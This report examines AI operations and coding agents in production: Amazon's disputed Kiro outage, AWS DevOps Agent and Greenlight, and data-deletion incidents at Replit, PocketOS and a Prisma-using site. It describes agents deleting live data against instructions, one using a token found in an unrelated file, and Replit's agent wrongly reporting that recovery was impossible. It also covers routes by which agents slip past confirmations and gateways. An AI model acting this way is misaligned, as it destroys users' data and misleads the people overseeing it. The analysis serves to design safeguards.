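Both sides therefore agree that Cost Explorer failed in mainland China in December, that the work involved AI tools and that the access controls were too loose. The exact day is not public, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) uses an approximate date of 15 December. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

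Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the Financial Times that this event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". A spokesperson then said it took place elsewhere within Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Amazon therefore denies that the event happened in AWS, but does not deny the event itself. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has described what Amazon Q Developer did, so the event provides little evidence about agents.

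Accounts of the December interruption's size also differ. Amazon says it affected one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer failed for all of AWS's mainland China business, which AWS runs separately. The interruption was still far smaller than the DynamoDB outage two months earlier.

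### How Kiro could reach production

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. Kiro can use the AWS credentials on an engineer's computer to do whatever the engineer's role allows. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon's defence is that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's *Privacy and security* page, updated in August 2026, describes a narrower default. Kiro edits and deletes files in a project without asking, but needs approval to run a command unless the user has put that command on a trusted list. Kiro matches commands to the list only by how they begin, so an engineer who trusts everything that starts with `aws`, to avoid approving harmless queries, also lets Kiro run commands that delete databases without approval.

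The command-line version has a mode that skips all confirmation. Kiro's *Security considerations* warns against using it in production because, for example, a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (virtual servers) might shut down running ones.

The settings may have been different in December 2025. If they were similar, Kiro could have deleted the environment in one of these ways:

- The engineer saw the deletion command and approved it.
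- The engineer had trusted such commands in advance, so Kiro didn't ask.
- The engineer approved a command that looked routine, such as a deployment, without realising that it would delete something.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests they had decided in advance to trust it. In that case, Kiro was at the self-directed stage. If the engineer approved the command, knowingly or not, Kiro was at the approved action stage and the approval did not prevent a mistake.

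Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair. Engineers often describe an environment in files that a program can use to rebuild it, and in a test copy, rebuilding may be quicker than finding the wrong setting. In production, the service is down until the rebuild finishes, and anything missing from the files may be lost. Kiro may have applied a method that works on test systems to a live one, but the published accounts don't include its reasoning.

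### User error or AI error

Amazon argues, with good reason, that any developer tool, with or without AI, or a manual action could have caused the same problem. An engineer can delete a live environment by typing a correct command in the wrong window, and Google's disk erasures happened without a language model. The role was too broad before Kiro did anything, so the role may be the root cause, as Zhao and colleagues define the term. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever command Kiro issued.

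But the argument shows only that a person could have caused the outage, and the dispute is about how likely that was. A script deletes an environment only if someone wrote it to do so, and an engineer who types a delete command normally knows what it does. An engineer who gives an agent a goal lets the agent choose the method, and may not foresee that it will choose a drastic one.

Suppose an engineer with the broad role would wrongly delete the environment in one of 10,000 repairs, and an agent with the same role would do so in one of 500. (Both rates are invented.) If each deletion causes a 13-hour outage, the average outage per repair is about 5 seconds for the engineer and 94 seconds for the agent. The role is therefore 20 times as dangerous when the agent uses it.

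AWS gives customers much the same warning on its security blog. Developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgment acts as a safeguard, but an agent that inherits them works much faster and without that judgment. In one of AWS's examples, an agent assigned to clean up temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. This advice is hard to reconcile with calling AI's involvement a coincidence.

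The term "user error" doesn't explain much either. Kiro's documentation makes users responsible for everything Kiro does. That may be a reasonable rule for liability, but it means every mistake by Kiro counts as a user error, whatever caused it. If the Financial Times's account is right, the outage required both the broad role and the agent's choice, so Amazon's explanation is incomplete.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

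Amazon probably has most of the evidence. It posted an internal postmortem, according to the Financial Times. A record of the Kiro session would be more useful than the postmortem, because it should contain the engineer's request, Kiro's plan and any approval. The record would support Amazon's account if the engineer asked for a rebuild, or read the deletion command and approved it. But if the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro deleted the environment without asking, Amazon was wrong to call the interruption "not an AI autonomy issue".

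Access logs alone may not be enough to tell an agent from an engineer when the agent uses the engineer's role. AWS can automatically mark requests that an agent sends through AWS's own tool servers, and a rule can then block the agent's deletions while allowing the engineer's. These marks are missing if the agent runs commands directly on the engineer's computer. In separate guidance, AWS describes the more basic precaution of giving each agent its own role and logging its activity separately from people's.

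Amazon could also repeat the task in a copy of the environment, with the same fault and the same role, and count how often Kiro and a group of engineers choose deletion. If Kiro never chose it in 50 independent runs, Amazon could be 95% confident that Kiro's deletion rate was below about 6%, but a rate under that limit could still be dangerous. Several deletions in 50 runs would be strong evidence against Amazon's account.

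Amazon also told The Register, more broadly, that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", and it stood by that statement in March 2026. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon provided no data for an independent analysis. Testing the claim would require comparing the number of incidents per change, with and without AI tools, for changes of similar risk. If AI tools doubled this rate, a comparison with equal numbers of changes in each group would need about 70 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the two in the Financial Times report.

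### Peer review as a demotion

After the interruption, Amazon trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. This reduces what an agent using an engineer's access can do on its own. Kiro previously needed at most its operator's approval, and now a second person is supposed to review the access too. Amazon had not formally granted Kiro its earlier authority, which came from the engineer's role and settings.

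The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the new rule or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Reviewing access is also weaker than reviewing changes. If a colleague approves an hour of access for a repair, Kiro can still delete the environment during that hour, but a colleague who has to approve the exact command might notice the deletion.

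Reviewing an action this destructive takes little time compared with the outage it could prevent. For example, a colleague might take 30 minutes to answer while the service is already down, and a wrong deletion might add 780 minutes of outage. Even if the colleague catches only half of all errors, review reduces the expected outage when the agent is wrong more than 7.7% of the time (30 ÷ (0.5 × 780)). If the service is still working, the wait causes no outage, so review makes sense at almost any error rate.

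However, the colleague has to read the request. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes, in connection with Kiro, Amazon's goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Amazon has also laid off thousands of people, and Quinn argues that it is cutting the staff it needs for the extra reviews. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. TechTarget reports that 96% of them did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it.

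Giving the agent a separate role would restrict it more firmly than review does. AWS advises customers to create such a role and attach a "permission boundary", which sets the maximum permissions the role can grant. The agent can then delete an environment only if both the role and the boundary permit it, so an error in the role alone would not let it do so. Amazon's "numerous safeguards" may include something like this, but the company has named only peer review and training. Amazon continued to use agents in operations after the interruption. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Kiro's own team used one to investigate production alarms, mostly by reading data.

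### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week around the start of March 2026. In the longest one reported, customers could not check out, view prices or open their accounts for six hours. According to Fortune (2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector.

Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A document prepared for it originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) and Nolan attribute it to CNBC. The reports don't establish whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed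 an embarrassing admission. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the notes also said that safeguards for generative AI tools were "not yet fully established".

Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

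This denial covers only one week's incidents, while the deleted reference was about a pattern going back months. It also refers to "AI-written code", a narrower category than "AI-assisted changes", which includes changes based on an AI tool's advice.

By Amazon's account, a tool at the advice stage contributed to an outage without changing anything itself. The engineer was the only check on the advice and did not catch the error. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed its date. An AI tool's answer can leave out the date, so it should include the source and when it was written. Amazon is right about the spread, though. Limiting how much a bad change can affect helps whether the bad advice comes from a program, a colleague or a wiki.

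It is less clear whether Amazon tightened its approval rules. The company says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. But Roytburg writes that CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment.

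The two accounts are compatible if the reset temporarily demotes every change, whether or not AI helped to make it. As with Microsoft's two-to-four-week trial, a minimum number of cases would be a better basis than a fixed 90 days.

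## AWS DevOps Agent and the Kiro team's triage agent

AWS made its operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, generally available to customers in March 2026, the same month Amazon met to discuss its retail outages. The agent investigates incidents and writes a plan for ending them. In AWS's published example, a separate coding agent then writes the change, a person approves it, and the company's usual deployment system applies it.

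### From alert to mitigation plan

An alert usually starts the investigation. At Granola, which makes a note-taking app, the agent starts automatically when a serious alarm fires in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. A person can also start it, as engineers at the restaurant software company Zenchef did during a company hackathon. They pasted in a customer-facing problem when monitoring showed nothing significant. The agent considered authentication as a possible cause, dropped it, looked at recent deployments and finally found wrong access settings on a server. If several tickets describe one incident, a triage step links the duplicates to the main investigation so that they don't start separate ones.

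The finished plan has step-by-step instructions and a summary of what to do and why. The user guide (AWS, 2026) also has sections on "agent-ready specifications" and on implementing recommendations, which suggests that AWS expects a person or another agent to make the change. However, customers can connect the agent to their own internal tools, which AWS says lets it automate actions. The changes it can make therefore depend partly on what those tools can do.

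In its general availability announcement, AWS reports that preview customers and partners saw up to 75% lower mean time to resolution, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy on root causes. The 75% is a maximum, yet AWS also says incidents are resolved three to five times as fast, and five times as fast would be an 80% reduction. The individual cases rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. For example, Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes and compared this with an estimated two hours for a hypothetical investigation.

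AWS doesn't give the number of incidents behind the 94% or name who judged them. If the agent was right in 47 of 50 incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from 83% to 99%. The agent could also identify the right cause and still recommend the wrong remedy. AWS suggests that customers rerun the agent on an incident from the past 30 days and compare the results. This takes little effort, but it's a fair test only if the agent can't read the ticket where engineers recorded the answer.

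### Code review as the approval point

In *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, AWS shows how to turn a plan into a change:

1. DevOps Agent finishes its plan, and a small program puts the plan in a queue.
2. A build machine starts, copies the company's code and turns the plan into a prompt for Kiro.
3. Kiro edits the application, or the template that describes its servers and databases, in a separate branch of the code.
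4. A script checks the edit and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. DevOps Agent's reasoning goes into the description.
5. A developer reviews the pull request. Merging it starts the deployment to production.

DevOps Agent is at the read-only investigation stage here, while the whole chain is at the approved action stage.

Kiro runs unattended, so AWS approves its reading, writing and command-line tools in advance. Kiro's instructions are to change at most three files, add or delete none, and do nothing if the prompt is unclear. The script enforces the file limit and protects certain files, but AWS lists no check for the rule about unclear prompts, so that rule depends on Kiro following it. Kiro can also run commands on the machine that runs the script. Microsoft found that its own agent could get around any control within its reach, so a company copying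 this design should set the repository itself to block direct changes to the main code.

The number of files a change touches is a poor measure of its blast radius. Changing one line in an infrastructure template can make AWS replace a database with a new one, and the reviewer has to notice this in a tiny pull request.

Code review still gives the reviewer more to judge than an "Approve" button does. It shows the exact change in a tool developers use every day, and they can often reverse that change with a later one. But review can be slow. AWS says the cycle takes minutes rather than hours but gives no timings. In the payment outage, writing, reviewing and deploying a fix for the leak would almost certainly take longer than a rollback, so a pull request is better suited to repairing the leak the next morning.

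The script checks only limits and syntax, so a fix for the wrong cause could pass every check. The example workflow ends at deployment, with no step in which DevOps Agent confirms that the service has recovered. The customer would have to add that step and a rule for when to reverse the change.

Other vendors advertise more automation. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), the president of NeuBird AI says the company's agent can build a security patch and help roll it out autonomously in "milliseconds to seconds", within customers' policies and approvals. That is almost certainly too little time to build and test a patch.

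### A diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds

The team that runs Kiro's servers uses Kiro to investigate its alarms. These servers pass users' requests to language models in several regions. At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm fired because responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, according to Somarouthu, a developer on the team.

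The diagnosis left two possible causes, a bug in production and a problem with scaling capacity. The engineer on call had to choose between escalating the incident and addressing the bug. Somarouthu doesn't report which cause was right or when the service recovered, so the case shows how quickly the agent narrowed the search but not how much sooner the service recovered for customers.

In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations on its own, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. The monthly bill equaled the price of nine of Kiro's most expensive subscriptions.

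A program watches the ticket queues and starts a separate Kiro session for each ticket. The session begins with an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one situation, and opens the full text of the one that matches. The team found that putting everything into the prompt stopped working at about the tenth runbook. The strongest available model leads the investigation and hands smaller jobs to cheaper models. For ambiguous decisions, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

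In another incident, errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. This pointed to uneven quotas and exposed a bug in another system. An engineer could have done the same matching, but probably not at night across dozens of accounts.

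Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, which explains why the team can leave it alone for most of an investigation. But that share is a weak measure of risk, because a single command can delete an environment. The limits on credentials are more important. Each unattended session gets its own credentials, which are read-only by default and cover only the task the agent has declared. If the agent requests administrator rights, it gets an error. In the December 2025 event, by contrast, Kiro apparently worked with an engineer's own broad permissions.

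### The team's mistakes and its rules for each action

The Kiro team's triage agent repeated errors in the team's documents. One outdated line in a reference document spread to several tickets before a person noticed, much as an old wiki page contributed to the outage at Amazon's retail site. At Western Governors University, DevOps Agent found the answer in internal documentation that nobody had discovered. An agent that reads everything will find outdated documents as well as useful ones, so the Kiro team now corrects the source document after each mistake.

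The system for learning from corrections also failed. When something interrupted a session, the system saved whatever text was waiting, including raw ticket comments, and later sessions treated that text as lessons. The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and removes bad ones every night. A false lesson can still pass the format check, though, and anyone who can write in a ticket might be able to plant one.

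Early versions also posted all their working in threads that customers could see. Some answers were confident but incomplete, and requiring the agent to rule out competing explanations before stating a conclusion helped more than any model upgrade. The team has stored hundreds of corrections from thousands of runs, but these don't give an error rate, because some were about presentation and some errors may have gone unnoticed. If people verified every result, the team could collect 1,500 checked cases in six months at 250 investigations a month.

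Somarouthu writes that there is no single autonomy setting. In one week, engineers told the agent to stop asking permission before it drafts a code change, because "the review is the approval", and told it never to resolve a ticket or change its severity.

Both forbidden actions affect whether a person looks at the problem, even though neither touches production. An agent that could close tickets could end an investigation based on its own wrong diagnosis. The changes the agent drafts to alarm thresholds raise the same concern. A looser threshold can silence an alarm without fixing the fault, so the mandatory human review matters even though the change looks harmless.

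These rules are in a text file that the model has to follow, but the limits on credentials work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

### How AWS Greenlight turns written rules into limits

AWS Greenlight is meant to extend that second kind of control to more detailed rules. AWS released it in preview on 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference. An earlier AWS feature turned plain-language policies into Cedar, a formal language for permissions (S&P Global, 2026). Greenlight adds automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. It can cover every case those rules and assumptions allow, not just the ones somebody has tested.

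Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process summarised here.

| When | What Greenlight does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A language model proposes rules based on runbooks, security standards and logs of past tool calls | Choose the documents and the allowed connections |
| Before deployment | Looks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources outside the approved access, and shows which recorded calls a change would block | Accept or reject the rules |
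| At each tool call | Blocks the call if it breaks a rule | Nothing |
| After deployment | Proposes new rules based on recent activity | Review and approve them |

The agent can reach only the tools and network addresses the team has allowed. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent enforces these rules, so the agent can't edit them. This works for tool calls because they have a fixed structure, with a name, fields and values that a program can compare with a rule.

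Suppose the payment company's runbook says no more than four copies of the service may be down at once. If a rule only limits each restart command to four copies, the agent could restart four and then another four a second later, taking down eight. Testing might miss this if nobody tried two commands in quick succession. A program that searches all possible sequences of commands would find it, and the company could then require the first four copies to be running again before the next restart.

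Frank Dickson, an analyst cited in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this search the main advance, along with rules that depend on what has already happened in a task. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) mentions combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records.

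### What the proofs leave untested

Some checks reach no conclusion, and a proof is reliable only if the rule and assumptions behind it are correct. Dickson notes that Greenlight assumes tools correctly report what they did. If the restart tool reports that four copies are back when they are still loading, the agent can take four more offline without breaking the rule. A rule written for one spelling of a value also misses other spellings. The lists of forbidden commands that Microsoft's customers use have the same weakness.

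The protection also works only if every relevant action passes through the gateway. Greenlight checks the gateway that a team specifies, but not whether the agent can use another one. A rule against deleting production environments would therefore have stopped Kiro in December 2025 only if its commands had gone through the gateway. AWS plans to support systems of several agents but hasn't released this yet. Until then, two agents might each restart four copies, eight in total, without either breaking its rules. Google avoids this problem by counting actions in one central service.

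Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst CBINEWS cites, asks what happens when an agent tries something no rule covers. An unapproved tool is blocked by default, but an approved tool may have uses nobody considered.

Turning a company's intentions into exact rules is probably the hardest part. In an interview in *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), AWS vice president Shawn Bice gave the example of an airline that makes 100,000 rebookings a day. Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded, and proved that it held. But a program can't check that rule until someone defines "stranded", perhaps as having a seat cancelled before another is confirmed. The proof then covers only that definition, and a passenger whose confirmed flight is cancelled an hour later is still stranded. Dickson points out more generally that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is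 right.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies will have to test each rule only once. This can be true only while the tools and the other rules stay the same. If a new version of the restart tool counts copies differently, the old proof no longer describes what the tool does.

### Are limits replacing a record of good behaviour?

AWS presents proof as a reason to give agents more autonomy. At re:Invent, its chief executive Matt Garman argued that small error rates add up too quickly for agents to do important work alone. He said an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The chance is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if errors are independent and the agent never corrects one.

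Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule, so an agent can still restart the wrong service if the rules allow it. If half of all errors break a rule, the chance of 1,000 steps without an uncaught error rises to 61%, and if nine in ten do, it rises to 90%. A blocked call also leaves the job undone.

Limits shorten the track record an agent needs before it acts alone. They mainly reduce the damage from a wrong action, while a track record shows how often the agent is wrong. By the earlier calculations, an agent that could corrupt payment data needs about 1,500 cases without an error. If an enforced limit keeps it away from that data, so that the worst it can cause is an hour's outage, it needs only 14. The lower number applies only if the limit blocks every route to the data.

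Existing practice mostly combines the two. Google requires both high precision and robust safety controls before an agent acts alone. The Kiro team's agent can investigate unattended because its credentials are limited, but a person must review every code change it drafts. In AWS's own example of automatic repair, a person decides whether to deploy. In December 2026, Greenlight's named customers were mostly planning or evaluating its use, and none had reported promoting an operations agent because of a proof.

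Dickson recommends running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, giving each rule a named owner, and keeping a person involved in irreversible actions until people trust the rules. The log remains useful after promotion. If the gateway starts blocking more of an agent's calls after a model update, the company has a reason to demote the agent before a harmful call gets through.

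## Production data deleted by coding agents

Rules like those in AWS Greenlight can restrict an agent only on the routes its owner knows about. In three cases between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents erased production data that their owners had not decided to let them delete. The owners had misjudged how much damage the agents could do with their access.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent, which writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app this way. The app's database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

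Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, because Replit had no way to enforce one.

Some database queries then returned nothing, and the agent ran commands, without Lemkin's approval, that deleted the data. SaaStr had not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live use. Like Kiro at AWS later that year, the agent may have used a method on live data that is normal on test systems.

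The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. SaaStr calls the false answer deception, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A language model without that information could easily have made up an answer. A user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

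Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent the missing documentation and began work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the test database, the change reaches production only when the user publishes the app and approves the change. This returns the agent to the read-only investigation stage for live data. The user still needs to review the changes carefully, because publishing drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms the rename.

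The separation did not reach every app until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion, when Replit shut down databases shared between apps. Under an older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps used the same one. The ban covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app uses another company's database, the agent's limits depend on the credentials in the project.

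### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the AI agent in Cursor, a code editor. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before release.

Reports disagree about how the agent reached production. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names an AWS key. However, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway confirms this. By Crane's account, the deletion happened as follows:

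1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway.
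4. Railway deleted the volume, which contained PocketOS's production data. This took nine seconds.

The API did not ask for confirmation. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but only if they made it on the website. A Railway employee had already explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer lost a volume through the same API request on 13 April.

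Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. In Railway's official response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict access by workspace, project or environment, not by type of action, so a token for managing production domains could probably still have deleted a production volume.

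The agent's written rules also prohibited destructive git commands (git keeps track of versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Read literally, this doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production, but the agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, so a filter would have had to detect the deletion request inside the command. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to stop this one.

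When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the fact and can make it plausible whether or not it is true. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the damage it caused could be reversed. The record of the request and the token is more reliable evidence.

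Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also had "disaster backups" at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. By then, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had asked about this kind of backup, and the employee answered that the deletion was permanent. A backup that only the hosting company can reach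 is well protected from a customer's agent, but the customer can't plan on it unless the company promises when and how it will restore the data.

Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours as well, and it also delays deleting the backups. This would have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway also promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Cooper promoted Railway's "Guardrails" feature after the incident, but at that point it had only two rules, both about public network access, and neither would have blocked the deletion.

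Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own tool server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can access and the agent gets short-lived access to a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. As with Greenlight's gateway, that is true only if the agent has no other means of access, such as an old token in a file.

### A production database used as a test copy, July 2026

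The third case involved a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, summarises the developer's account on Reddit. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and knowingly let the agent run commands there so that it could fix problems with the database's structure and content.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases. Prisma can work out what structure a database should have by replaying all past changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first without asking. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes how the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma deleted all 22 tables, then began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes that didn't include two newer tables, so those two disappeared entirely.

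The site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Requiring a person to approve each command might not have prevented this deletion. "Diff" usually means a comparison, which sounds harmless. The reviewer would have had to notice that one setting in a long command contained the production database's address, and know that Prisma empties whatever database that setting points to.

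The agent stopped within minutes and accurately told the developer that it had destroyed the database, whereas Replit's agent gave an inaccurate report. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, while people stop and ask for help. This agent did not keep going, but three cases are too few to tell which behaviour is typical.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presents Prisma's view and promotes its new version, Prisma 8. Prisma 8 compares two stored descriptions of the database's structure without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to confuse with a live one. It also has no command for resetting a database. Madden admits that no tool can stop a program with a database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

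### Promotion through credentials

In the first two cases, the agent's owner had forbidden the action or never asked for it, but the credentials allowed it. An instruction in a prompt is part of the text a language model uses to choose its next step, but the database or hosting company never receives that instruction. It receives a request with a valid credential, and Railway treated the agent's request exactly like one from a deployment script.

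An agent therefore has as much authority as the most powerful credential it can find and use without asking. When Crane saved the domain token in a file, he unknowingly gave the token's permissions to every agent that could read the file and run commands. The agent's settings did not change, so a review of them would have missed the new access. Kiro apparently gained its power over Cost Explorer in a similar way, through an engineer's role. To find such access, a team has to search the files and settings an agent can read, list the credentials there and check with each provider what they allow.

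A confirmation step helps only if the agent can't complete it. Madden points out that when a database tool won't run without a person present, its error message often names the option that skips the confirmation. An agent trying to finish its task may then add that option. Crane wants providers to confirm deletions through a separate channel, such as a text message. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked agents from running the most destructive commands without a person's consent, but only when it detects the agent.

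Delayed deletion does not depend on detection, but it covers only the kind of deletion the provider designed it for. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a volume, but an agent with the database password could still empty the tables inside it without deleting the volume. Replit's documentation likewise distinguishes recovering a removed database from restoring deleted rows.

### What makes a backup independent

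A backup is independent if no single action or credential can destroy both it and the original. Suppose the live data and the backup each have a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If the backup is in the same volume, deleting the volume removes both, so the chance is close to 1%. The backup then provides almost no protection against deletion, although it can still undo a bad edit.

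Keeping backups on a second volume is not enough if the same token can delete both volumes. It is safer to let the production system add backups but not delete them, and to keep the credential that can delete them off any machine an agent uses.

An independent backup can still be out of date. PocketOS's three-month-old copy survived, but it lacked every reservation made since. Railway's off-site backup was independent and recent enough, but Crane didn't know whether it existed. A team can test its backups by regularly restoring one to an empty database, timing the process and checking how much recent data is missing.

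### Human error and the missing denominator

People also delete production databases by mistake. Madden writes that older versions of Prisma suggested a full reset when they could not handle a database's state, and that people followed the suggestion and lost their data long before agents did the same. A person could also have made the July 2026 mistake, since anyone can paste an address into the wrong field.

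The objection is weaker for PocketOS. An engineer fixing a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token and then use it to delete a disk. Abdelwahab, whose company had a reason to blame the agent, similarly argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it. But as with Cost Explorer, narrower access would have prevented the loss whether a person or an agent sent the request.

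Nobody knows how often agents make such mistakes, because successful sessions go unreported. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 relevant cases between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Those 188 cases include runaway spending and unauthorised payments as well as deletions. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. It used a blog series, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), to promote Agent Guardian, its product for controlling agents.

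The 188 cases show that such harm occurs, but not how often. To illustrate with invented figures, if agents had run 10 million sessions with access to production in that period, 188 cases would be one in about 53,000 sessions. If only one harmful session in 100 became public, the true rate would be one in about 530. Comparing agents with people would also require people's error rate on the same tasks, with the same credentials.

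A team needs these rates to decide whether an agent should work in production at all, but it needs much less information to decide to remove an unnecessary credential. Suppose replacing a broad token with a narrower one takes 10 minutes, and recovering from a deletion takes 200 hours of work. The replacement saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing a deletion over the token's lifetime. Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but that he had thought "we were protected" before the deletion.

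## What research systems, benchmarks and surveys show

Controlled studies count successes as well as failures, so they could provide the error rates that public reports of deleted databases lack. So far they have provided these rates for diagnosis and for repairs on test systems, but hardly at all for automatic action in production.

### Authority and evidence in 22 systems

In a November 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. They gave each system a level based on the strongest thing it did during its evaluation without a new human decision, whatever its designers intended.

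| Level | What the system does | Stage | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Advice | 0 |
| L1 | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Advice | 14 |
| L2 | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Read-only investigation | 6 |
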